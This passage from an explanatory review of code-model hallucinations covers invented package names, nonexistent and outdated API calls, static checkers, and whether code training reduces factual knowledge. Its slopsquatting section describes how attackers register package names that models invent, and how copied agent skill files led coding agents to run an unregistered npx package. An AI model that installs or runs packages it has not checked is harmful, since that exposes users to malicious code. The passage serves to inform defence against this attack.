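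A counting error could also explain why the rate hardly varied with model size or temperature. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, it was 20.41% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion, and raising the larger model's temperature from 0 to 5 hardly changed its rate. By contrast, the open models that Spracklen and colleagues tested invented more than half of their Python packages at the highest temperatures. A parser that misreads the same correct code every time would produce much the same pattern as the Qwen results, though Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little Rust in training for size to help.

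A wrong crate name in Rust code is also less dangerous than one in an install command, because the build tool downloads a crate only if the project's settings file, `Cargo.toml`, lists it. If the name appears only in the code, the build normally fails.

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models for shell commands that install packages for the Go language. They tested the effect of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits so that it fits on a cheaper machine. On tasks from Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 40.60% of package names at full precision, 43.04% with 8-bit parameters and 96.11% with 4-bit ones.

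Larger models gave mixed results. On the same tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of invented names fell from 34.00% at full precision to 10.21% at 4 bits, but it also named far fewer packages (1,655 against 4,185). On tasks derived from a list of Go packages, its rate rose from 50.76% at 8 bits to 60.11% at 4 bits. Heavy compression does not always make invention worse, but people who run small compressed models on their own computers have good reason to check every name.

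Haque and colleagues' rates are also approximate. A Go package's name is usually a web address, often on GitHub, and they counted a package as real if its address responded. An address can respond without hosting a Go package, and they note that some packages can be installed even though their addresses do not respond.

### Slopsquatting

Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" and Andrew Nesbitt, who runs a service that tracks open-source packages, with spreading it. A slopsquatting attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which suggested packages do not exist, and registers one of those names. This requires no special access to the model and no access to the victim's computer. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload, and Churilov's full set of answers cost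 only about $1,160.

The attack works only if the victim gets a name that the attacker has already seen. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, so an attacker would usually have had to study the model that the victim used. Churilov's 104 shared names could reach users of all five models. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

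Churilov offers two explanations for the shared names. Tutorials and forum posts may call a package by an informal name that all the models learn, or the models may extend the same naming conventions too far. The prompts could be another cause, because some contain a wrong package name, and every model that copies it appears to have invented it.

An outsider can't register some of the 104 names. Four are npm names reserved for the Ember organisation, and PyPI blocks some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. PyPI's security team told Churilov that 41 names on the earlier, longer list could still be registered, but no such figure exists for the corrected list. More than half of the 104 names are a single edit away from the name of a real package, so they would also suit an attacker who relies on human typing errors.

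People registered 25 of the names, about 1% of the total, within about six months. One was an npm package that contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

These figures can't show whether attackers choose names because models invent them, because Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. Churilov could still test the effect of publicity, having accidentally left the list of shared names public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. People registered one of the 104 names on that list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. But the main archive of the list had only 20 downloads, and the study could have detected only a jump from 1% to about 10%, so the result gives little reassurance about a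 list that attackers were actually sharing.

Of the 23 suggested names known to have once carried malware, 13 now belong to harmless placeholders that npm put there after removing the malware. The other ten were PyPI packages that no longer exist. The models still suggest these names even though the registries have removed the malware. The original attackers may have been counting on typing errors rather than exploiting language models.

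It is also unclear whether the malicious npm package `unused-imports` was a case of slopsquatting. Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, thinks it may have been but says nobody can prove what the attacker intended. The tool programmers want is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and a model can easily drop the first part of the name. In early February, after npm had taken control of the malicious package, it was still getting 233 downloads a week.

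Researchers have shown that an invented package name can attract installs. According to Willison, Bar Lanyado found the invented name `huggingface-cli` by asking several models 2,500 programming questions. Durnas reports that after Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, the package appeared in the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public projects. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed it, even if they had not used a language model.

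The name `react-codeshift` had spread before anyone published a package under it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming it on npm on 14 January 2026, when 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for coding agents to use it. The instructions were in "skill" files, which an agent reads before doing a particular kind of job. They used `npx`, a command that can download an npm package and run it in one step. Eriksen's package was empty, but downloads began anyway.

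Durnas traces the name to a single upload of 47 skill files written by a language model. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. People then copied the files, adapted them and translated them into Japanese without checking that the package existed. The 237 repositories are therefore mostly copies of one mistake, and are weak evidence of how often models invent this name. An agent following one of these files would have been exposed even if its model never made up package names.

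The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions. npm's download counts do not show who fetched a package or why, so some of these downloads may have come from mirrors and security scanners. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did, so any agents that ran the command received nothing harmful.

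## Functions, arguments and versions that do not exist

A model can choose the right library and then call a function that the library never had, or one that its developers have since removed. An attacker can't register a missing function the way one can register a missing package, so the usual result is just a program that crashes. Here is one example of each fault:

| Fault | Example | Python error |
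|---|---|---|
| Missing function | `pd.read_word("report.docx")` | `AttributeError` |
| Missing argument | `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=r"\W")` | `TypeError` |
| Wrong type (text instead of a number) | `photo.rotate("90")` | `TypeError` |
| Removed function | `tf.Session()` in TensorFlow 2 | `AttributeError` |
| Function not yet added | `np.unique_values(a)` in NumPy 1.26 | `AttributeError` |

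The prefixes `pd`, `tf` and `np` are the usual short names for pandas, TensorFlow and NumPy, and `CountVectorizer` belongs to scikit-learn.

Outdated calls are easy to mistake for invented ones because they raise the same errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues illustrate "imaginary" features with four examples, but three of these exist or once existed. `tf.Session()` worked in TensorFlow 1, older releases of scikit-learn let programs import `joblib` from `sklearn.externals`, and `numpy_indexed` is a package on PyPI. The fourth, a `suffixes` argument for `pd.DataFrame`, never existed, though another pandas function, `merge`, has an argument with that name.

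### Checking a program without running it

A static checker reads a program's text without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used six models and three sets of Python problems to find out how many library errors such checkers can catch. The problems require libraries and come with tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 problems covering seven libraries, ODEX has 945 covering 79, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 covering 139. Five of the models date from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3B. The sixth, Qwen3 8B, came out in 2025.

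The paper's abstract reports nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but its tables suggest a lower range. The 8.1% matches GPT-4's result on DS-1000, which is a share of failures, not of all responses. The paper gives shares of all responses only for the three small models, where they range from 5.4% to 22.2%. For GPT-4 on BigCodeBench, 20.4% of programs failed to run and 36.6% of those failures were library errors, so about 7.5% of responses had library errors.

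Two of the tools, mypy and Pyright, are ordinary type checkers. They rely on stubs, files that list a library's functions, the arguments each accepts and the type of value it returns. In the earlier program that shrinks a photograph, Pillow declares that `Image.open` returns an image, so the checker treats `photo` as an image from that line on. If a later line calls `photo.shrink`, the checker finds no such function for images and reports an error before anything runs.

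The third tool is a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next. A script extracts a library's functions and arguments from its docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside the code, and converts them into rules. The grammar accepts any text until it reaches a library's name or usual abbreviation, such as `np.`, and then accepts only what the rules allow. It can't track variables or names that a program imports directly. It missed the `punctuation_pattern` error because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly, so the library's name did not appear in the call.

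Pyright raised a warning for 85% of the library errors in Claude 3's DS-1000 programs but for only 14% of those in GPT-3.5's BigCodeBench programs. The grammar caught between 6% and 20%. These figures overstate detection, because a warning counts as a success even when it concerns something else in the same faulty program. So the team examined 600 library errors by hand, 200 from each set of problems. The table gives percentages for the two type checkers together.

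| Problems | Any warning | Warning about the actual fault | Fault that a static checker could in principle find |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The last column shows the team's estimate of the best that static methods could do. The estimate is based on the judgement of human annotators, who agreed fairly well with each other.

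Better engineering could help the checkers find more of the errors that they can in principle detect. In pandas, for example, `df["price"]` selects a single column, while `df[["price", "tax"]]` gives a smaller table, and columns and tables support different functions. A checker that tracked such values through the whole program would find many more errors.

A checker can't catch some other faults because they depend on something outside the program's text. For example, whether filtering a table will leave any rows depends on the data. Stubs also omit some requirements. NumPy's `np.random.choice` rejects a list of pairs because it needs a one-dimensional list, but its stub does not record the number of dimensions.

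Many errors also come from vague problem descriptions. A BigCodeBench problem may ask for a function that handles a "dataset". If the model writes code for a pandas table and the test supplies a NumPy array, the program can stop with an `AttributeError` even though the model has invented nothing. Unclear inputs or outputs account for 36.9% of the sampled errors in ODEX and 34.1% in BigCodeBench, but only 1.1% in DS-1000, where the problem descriptions are longer. Counting invented names by Python's error types therefore gives too high a figure for ODEX and BigCodeBench.

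Static checkers also raise false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 BigCodeBench programs that Pyright flagged contained an error. The errors that checkers do find still have to be repaired. When OpenAI's o3-mini tried to repair GPT-4's failed DS-1000 programs, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%.

The grammar can also block invalid names as a model writes code. On ODEX, this reduced library errors for all three small models, but two of them then solved fewer problems. On BigCodeBench, library errors rose for two of the three. Docstrings are often incomplete, so a grammar built from them can block correct code.

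Asking a second language model to check the code is less reliable than looking the function up. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compared the two methods on code that models had converted from old Android functions to new ones. GPT-5 mini often approved broken code and rejected valid code, while a lookup in a record of the real functions raised no false alarms. Measuring similarity to a correct answer is also unreliable, since one snippet with an invented element scored almost 0.96 out of 1.

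### Outdated calls

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, studied what happens when a library changes after a model's training data ends. They collected 270 changes that popular Python libraries made after December 2023. Of these, 45 removed or deprecated a function (a deprecated function still works, but its developers advise against it), 128 modified one and 97 added one. They tested 11 models: three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. All had training cutoffs before these changes, so the results describe older models.

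Each prompt described one change and asked for a short program that used it. In a second round, the prompt also included the function's documentation, with its arguments and examples. A third round added reasoning prompts, which told the model to think through the change first and check its code afterwards. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program used the change at all. If it did, the team ran the program with the matching version of the library.

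The table shows how often three of the models wrote a program that used the change and ran, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 42% | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 72% | 80% |

Documentation made more difference than model size or reasoning prompts. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder with documentation beat a version 25 times as large that had only the description. Across all 11 models, the share of programs that used the change rose from 74.6% to 92.9% with documentation. Among those programs, the share that ran rose from 42.6% to 66.4%, and reasoning prompts then raised it to about 74%. The study did not test whether the programs that ran gave correct results.

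Even with documentation and reasoning prompts, 195 programs did not properly adopt the change. Ashik and colleagues class 42.1% of these as omissions, where the model ignored the change. Another 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Of the failures, 173 came from modified functions, probably because the change was often to a single argument in a function the model had already learned.

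When the function was new, the model rarely invented a call once it had the documentation. It failed in 19 of 1,067 attempts, and about 12 of those failures (63%) contained an invented call.

Some omissions would not bother a user. NumPy 2.0 added `np.unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in an array. When asked to demonstrate it, GPT-4o mini wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, which uses the new function's name for a variable and calls an older function. The model did not follow the instruction, but `np.unique` still exists and gives the right answer.

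A further 781 programs used the change but did not run. Wrong arguments caused 26.6% of these failures and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%, while almost half were unrelated to the change. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly used `cubature`, a new SciPy function for computing integrals, but specified the calculation rule as `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. The program would have failed even with the correct spelling, because that rule needs at least two variables and the program had one. A type checker would accept the misspelling, since the argument can be any text. Python raises a `ValueError` for it, which is not one of the four errors that Miranda-Pena and colleagues count.

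An outdated call was once correct and usually has a known replacement, so a tool can keep a table of old and new functions. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes one such tool, ReplaceAPI, which cuts off the model's output at a deprecated call, inserts the current function and lets the model continue. Tran, Vu and Dinh (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, instead retrain the model to make the old call less likely and its replacement more likely. This could harm a project that still depends on the old release, where the old call is correct. Installing the older version of the library can also solve the problem.

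Unlike a deprecated function, an invented one has no replacement to list in a table, and no older release will make it work. Either the tool has to reject the name and show the model which functions the library has, or the model has to report that the library lacks the feature. Invented functions are easier to notice than deprecated ones because the program stops when it reaches one. A deprecated function may keep working for years, so tests can pass until an upgrade removes it.

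Documentation helps with both if it matches the installed version. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) suggests using documentation to supply the changing details and fine-tuning models to apply them better. ReCode uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose.

### Results from 2026

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) lists the public functions in 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, so it can separate invented calls from outdated ones. Models had to fill in a missing call in real code, given a description of the function and the library's version. They had no tools and could not reason before answering. The table shows percentages for PyTorch functions that changed between releases. A few answers fit none of the categories.

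| Model | Correct | Real but wrong function | Function from another version | Function that never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.6 | 17.4 | 0.4 | 18.3 |

In PyTorch, three of these four models invented functions more often than they chose a wrong real one. Cipollone and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly confuse real functions and seldom invent them is true of NumPy but not of those PyTorch results. Some functions counted as invented may be real but undocumented, because the benchmark counts a function as public only if the documentation also lists it.

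Functions from another version were rare, but this error was more common with arguments. When GPT-5.5 had to list every argument of PyTorch functions from memory, 6.3% of the arguments it gave belonged to a different version and 6.5% had never existed. It made fewer such errors when writing code, where it could leave out arguments it did not need.

Stating the version in the prompt did not improve accuracy for any of the model families. Adding a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, though part of that gain must come from telling the model what the call should do. Letting three of the models reason raised their scores on PyTorch, but they still did worse on functions that had changed, especially in recent releases.

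Models also reject false function names more often than false package names, at least in Java. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models prompts about things that do not exist. They accepted nonexistent Java functions on 33% of prompts and nonexistent npm packages on 94%. For the largest models, the rates were 15% and 87%. The prompts induced these errors, so these rates can't be compared with those in the table.

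### Two ways to count

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, proposed two measures for calls. They treat a call as having two elements, its name and whether it takes arguments, and count how many are wrong:

micro hallucination number = hallucinated elements / calls

macro hallucination rate = calls with at least one hallucinated element / calls

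Suppose a model writes five calls. Three are correct, one has only a wrong name, and one has a wrong name and passes arguments to a function that takes none. The three hallucinated elements across five calls give a micro number of 0.6, and the two faulty calls out of five give a macro rate of 40%. Only the micro number distinguishes a call with one fault from a call with two, and neither measure detects a wrong value such as `genz-malek`.

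In practice, the macro rate also seems to include real functions that were the wrong choice. In each of the paper's main tests, the share of calls with the right name and the share with a hallucination add up to 100% to 104%, so almost every wrong name must count as a hallucination, even if the project has a function of that name.

### Rare libraries and private code

Models do worse with functions they have seldom or never seen. Chen and colleagues tested four small versions of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder from 2023 on an internal Huawei project. The macro hallucination rate was 12.75% for calls to outside libraries and 85.25% for calls to the project's own functions.

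Public training data does not include a project's private functions, so models generate names that follow common conventions. One Java program had a function called `willReact`, which reports whether a character will react. Code Llama 7B wrote `getReact` instead, following the common Java custom of starting such names with "get". Including the valid function names in the prompt still left an average hallucination rate of 44%. Chen and colleagues did better with MARIN, a tool that reads the project's files, adds the relevant parts to the prompt and blocks any name that would not be valid at that point. On a set of public Java projects, MARIN cut Code Llama 7B's hallucination rate from 73.3% to 15.8%, whereas adding similar code from the project to the prompt reduced it only to 67.9%.

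Code models can also struggle with public functions that are rarely used. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested IBM's Granite-Code-20B on such functions for cloud services, and only 32.21% of the model's calls were valid. About 40% of all its calls, or 59.12% of the invalid ones, named a function that did not exist.

Newer models still make errors with a specialist library. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) tested models on 2,000 tasks in pandapower, a Python library for simulating electricity grids. The models often invented functions or misused arguments on the first try. Selected documentation and up to three rounds of repair raised accuracy by 32 to 56 percentage points for every model with at least seven billion parameters. This gain combines both remedies,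 so the effect of documentation alone is unclear.

Whether a library is unfamiliar depends on the model. *Option-GRPO* (2026) tests coding with 12 software kits that were meant to be unfamiliar, but by the paper's own threshold, nine were already familiar to GPT-5.5 and ten to Claude Opus 4.8. One kit, reflexio, was familiar to Claude but not to GPT-5.5.

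## What training on code does to knowledge of the world

People also ask coding models about tax rules, drug doses and the dates of wars. By a simple argument, a coding model should get more of these questions wrong than a general model, because code replaces some of the ordinary text in its training data and so it learns fewer facts about the world. Where it lacks a fact, it would give an invented one instead of answering "I don't know".

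The conclusion depends on every step of this argument, and each step can fail. Code can be added to the training data without removing any text. A model trained on less text can still contain about as much factual knowledge, and a model with little knowledge can still output "I don't know".

### Share and amount

Ordinary prose made up only 7% of the extra training that turned Llama 2 into Code Llama, or about 35 billion tokens of prose. Rozière and colleagues trained the model on their code collection about twice over, but on only about 1% of their much larger prose collection. Llama 2 had already been trained on general text, so the extra training did not reduce the amount of general text it had learned from. But it could still make the model forget facts, because the updates that improve its predictions of code also change parameters that its factual answers depend on. Rozière and colleagues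 included the prose to help the model keep its skill with natural language.

Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba released in 2025, is closer to the case in the argument. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, Alibaba pretrained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code. The remaining 30% is still 2.25 trillion tokens, so a model trained mostly on code can also be trained on a large amount of text.

General models are also trained on code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, put the share of code at 4.5% of the pretraining data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. A higher share of code means less text only if the total amount of data stays the same. Isolating the effect of code therefore requires varying its share and the total amount of data separately.

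### A controlled experiment

Comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 cannot do this, because Code Llama has had more training in total as well as more code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore trained their own models from scratch. Each had 374 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The team trained five models on each mixture of English web text and code from public GitHub projects, each from a different random starting point.

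In one setting, every model read 132 billion tokens in total, and the share of code went from 0 to 90%. More code therefore meant less text, down to about 13 billion tokens at the top of the range. In the other setting, every model read the same 132 billion tokens of text, and the team added code on top:

total tokens = text tokens / (1 − share of code)

At 50% code, the total is 132 / 0.5, or 264 billion tokens. The team stopped there because the total grows without limit as the code share approaches 100%.

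One of the tests used multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has. Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The slope was −0.084 with the total fixed and −0.097 with the text fixed. A slope of −0.084 means that the line drops by 8.4 percentage points from no code to all code, or 4.2 points from no code to half code.

| Setting | Text read at 50% code | Accuracy on the line at 0% code | Accuracy on the line at 50% code |
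|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixed | 66 billion tokens | 24.6% | 24.6 − 4.2 = 20.4% |
| Text fixed | 132 billion tokens | 24.0% | 24.0 − 4.85 ≈ 19.2% |

In the fixed-text setting, the models with 50% code were trained on as much text as the models with no code, and on twice as much as the half-code models in the other setting. Their accuracy still fell by about a fifth of its starting value, so the loss of facts cannot be due only to code taking the place of text.

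A likely reason is that a small network has a limited number of parameters, and those it uses to predict code may no longer be available for facts. If so, the effect should shrink in larger models. Petty and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training on a lower proportion of text weakens tendencies that help a model deal with language. They did not test either explanation.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, and may not be real. The horse question offers six choices, so guessing would get about 17% of such questions right, and 19% or 20% is hardly better. The published measure of how closely the results follow each line does not resolve either doubt, since it is near 1 even for lines that are almost flat.

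Petty and colleagues also picked out general knowledge because its scores fell. It is one of 204 tasks in the BigBench benchmark, and among so many some will fall by luck. To check for this, they shuffled the code shares at random within each task and recalculated the slopes. The real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones, and the tasks that benefited most from code gained more than chance would explain. The lower quartile of the slopes, which would show unusually large losses, did not differ significantly from chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that code helps with some tasks, such as arithmetic, than that it harms general knowledge. General-knowledge scores did fall at almost the same rate in both settings, which is some evidence of a real loss, but the settings are not fully independent because they share the same starting mixture of pure text.

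### When code helps

Aryabumi and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, found a clearer loss on harder questions. They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares from 0 to 100%, and tested them on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two large collections of factual questions. The score was 3.4% lower at 25% code than for the model trained without code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. These drops are relative, so a score of 10 would fall to 6.9 at 75% code.

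The line that Petty and colleagues fitted in their fixed-total setting gives relative drops of about 9% at 25% code and 26% at 75%. Aryabumi and colleagues also found a decline, but theirs was uneven. The first quarter of code did very little damage, and most of the damage came when text had become scarce. A straight line would not capture this change in slope. Aryabumi and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens, so adding code meant removing text, and results from their six models cannot separate the damage caused by the code from the damage caused by the missing text.

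The order of training also mattered. In another test, Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model first on an even mixture of code and text, then on text with only 10% code. It scored about 4% higher on world knowledge than a model trained on text alone. If the whole run came to 400 billion tokens, as the paper implies, the model with the mixed start had read about 280 billion tokens of text, 30% less than the text-only model's 400 billion.

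The exact size of that gain is uncertain. The paper reports that the model with the mixed start did 21% better than one that began with code alone, but its other figures imply a gap of only 4%. Both figures still favour the mixed start. World knowledge was also consistently worse without a return to text. The model with the mixed start beat one that trained on half code throughout by 22%.

Code helped in the final phase too. Developers often end pretraining with a "cooldown", in which they give more weight to their best data and make smaller and smaller updates. Aryabumi and colleagues tested cooldowns of 40 billion tokens on the model with the mixed start. Cooldown raised the world-knowledge score by 10.1% with 20% code in the data, compared with 3.1% without code. They did not establish why. Perhaps code helps the model understand a question or use what it has stored, in which case it could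 score higher without knowing more facts.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, provide some support for that idea. They described the contents of seven boxes, moved objects between them in up to 12 steps and asked what each box then contained. Code Llama did better than Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder did better than the general model it came from. The gains were minor for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and for CodeGemma. The task doesn't test knowledge of the world, because the prompt contained all the necessary information. But the results suggest that training on code can make a model better at working with facts in its prompt, even if it also makes the model worse at recalling facts from memory.

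### What small models cannot show

Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the test of training order with models of 2.8 billion parameters. The ranking stayed the same, and world-knowledge scores nearly tripled. Size therefore made far more difference than any moderate change in the share of code. They tested different shares of code only on the smaller models, so the drops of 3.4%, 31% and 86% apply to those models.

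Current code models are larger still. The biggest Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the models Petty and colleagues trained. Its pretraining data included about 17 times as much non-code material as the 132 billion tokens of text they used. If code and facts compete for limited capacity, results from a tiny network will exaggerate the problem. Many code models also start from a finished general model, whereas Petty and colleagues mixed code with text from the beginning.

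Neither experiment measured how often models make false statements. Petty and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that gave the models no way to decline. They also tested the models without any post-training, and name the interaction between post-training and the share of code as a subject for future work.

### Scores of released models

The best evidence about current models comes from comparing a code-specialised model with a general one from the same company, such as Qwen3-Coder-Next with its parent, Qwen3-Next. Their MMLU scores are almost equal, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives results for four more tests of knowledge and reasoning. The coding model scored 0.04 points higher than its parent on MMLU-Redux and 0.95 higher on GPQA, but 0.37 lower on MMLU-Pro and 1.25 lower on SuperGPQA. These results show no sign of the heavy losses seen in small models trained on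 a high share of code.

But like MMLU, these tests list the possible answers, and several test reasoning as much as recall. A question like "In which year did this treaty come into force?" is a harder test of memory when no answers are listed. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions of this kind, but the Qwen Team's comparison does not include it. Independent testers often concentrate on coding too. Every benchmark result for the model on Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B* page is in software engineering.

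The most useful scores come from *AA-Omniscience*, a newer test that Artificial Analysis runs itself on both kinds of model. It has 6,000 questions in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly as of March 2026. Where a model offers several reasoning settings, the scores within each pair are for the same setting.

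| Code-specialised model | Correct | General model | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15.8 | Qwen3-Next | 17.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.8 | Qwen3-30B, July 2025 version | 15.1 | +0.7 |
| Devstral Small, May 2025 version | 15.9 | Mistral Small 3.1 | 15.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 38.7 | GPT-5 | 40.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 39.2 | GPT-5.1 | 37.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 40.7 | GPT-5.2 | 43.8 | −3.1 |

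The coding model did better in half of the pairs. With 6,000 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of about 1.3 points between models that score around 16%, or 1.8 points between models that score around 40%. Only three of the differences are larger than these, and all three favour the general model. So there may be a small loss of two or three points, but it doesn't appear in every pair.

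Ordinary updates can change a model's score more than specialising in code does. Alibaba's July update raised the general Qwen3-30B's score without reasoning by 3.4 points, from 11.7%, which is more than the gap in any of the pairs. Comparing Qwen3-Coder-30B with the earlier version would seem to show that training on code *improves* knowledge of the world.

The software questions complicate the comparison because a coding model might do better on them and worse on the rest. If they make up a sixth of the test, a five-point gain on software would cancel out a one-point loss in every other area. Coding models may not have an advantage on software questions, though, since Yang and colleagues found mixed results when they compared Qwen's coding and general models on facts about programming.

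Two coding models without a close general counterpart had very different results. Qwen3-Coder-480B answered only 14.7% of the questions correctly, fewer than Alibaba's general model with 235 billion parameters (16.8%) and fewer even than Qwen3-Coder-30B. One would expect this result if training on 70% code had left a very large model short of facts. However, GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI also specialised for code, scored 51.8%, higher than every model on the list except three from Google's Gemini 3 family.

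The pairs also differ in ways other than the amount of code in their training data. The Qwen Team's data for Qwen3-Coder-Next ran to 30 September 2025, so they may cover events that Qwen3-Next's data do not. When choosing examples for Qwen3-Coder-Next's later training, the team also used a judging model that scored answers partly on factual accuracy. OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much more code a Codex model was trained on than its general counterpart.

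### Lacking a fact and asserting a false one

Accuracy shows how often a model produces the right answer. It cannot show what happens the rest of the time, when the model may state something false or say that it does not know. Artificial Analysis measures this separately, with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

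Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines the other 45. Its accuracy is 40% and its hallucination rate is 15/60, or 25%. If it guessed on those 45 and got them all wrong, its accuracy would still be 40%, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

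The number of false answers that a user sees depends on both figures:

false answers per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Real models differ almost as much as the invented ones in this example. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower accuracy, 16%, and a lower hallucination rate, 26%. For newer models, the hallucination rate can be roughly estimated from accuracy and an overall score published by Artificial Analysis (2025), which adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The score is scaled from −100 to 100, so accuracy minus the score gives the percentage of wrong answers.

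| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56 | 40 | 4 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | about 63% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 on this test, and also less than half as many false ones. The two Gemini models make a clearer comparison because their accuracy is almost the same, yet false answers fell from about 40 to 22 per 100 between versions. Claude Fable 5 gave many more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but about as many false ones, because it declined to answer less often.

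MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on a later version of the company's list, at 1%. Other models of that size on the March list answered only 4% to 7% of the questions correctly. Evidently, a model can contain very little knowledge of the world and still produce almost no false statements about it.

The argument about code is weakest here. Qwen3-Coder-Next answered 1.8 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Qwen3-Next. Suppose, for illustration, that both had a hallucination rate of 80%. The coding model would then give about 1.4 more false answers per 100 questions, which few users would notice. If specialisation also raised its rate from 80% to 90%, it would give another 8.4. A change in how often the model answers rather than abstains could therefore affect the number of false answers several times as much as the loss of facts,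 and could raise or lower it.

Training on code does not obviously make a model more willing to guess. That willingness depends heavily on later training and on whether the developers' tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. A small piece of evidence comes from Code Llama (2023), in which Rozière and colleagues gave some of their models a further stage of instruction training on about 5 billion tokens, one hundredth of the amount in the main code stage. These Code Llama – Instruct models did significantly better on tests of truthfulness but somewhat worse at coding. They had trained on the same code as the models without that stage, so the difference must come from the instruction training.

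Comparisons of current models don't settle whether specialising in code makes false statements about the world more common. The models in the Qwen and Codex pairs differ in their later training as well as in their training on code, so even a large gap in hallucination rates would not show that the code caused it. To isolate the effect of code, a developer would have to continue training two copies of the same general model, one on code and the other on the same amount of ordinary text. Both copies would then need identical instruction training and a test that lets them decline to answer and scores software questions separately.

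## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that lacks a fact often makes up an answer instead of saying "I don't know". Researchers have looked for the reason in the statistics of training text, package naming conventions, mistakes on the web, benchmark scoring and signals inside the network. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about which names a model will invent.

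### Facts that appear only once

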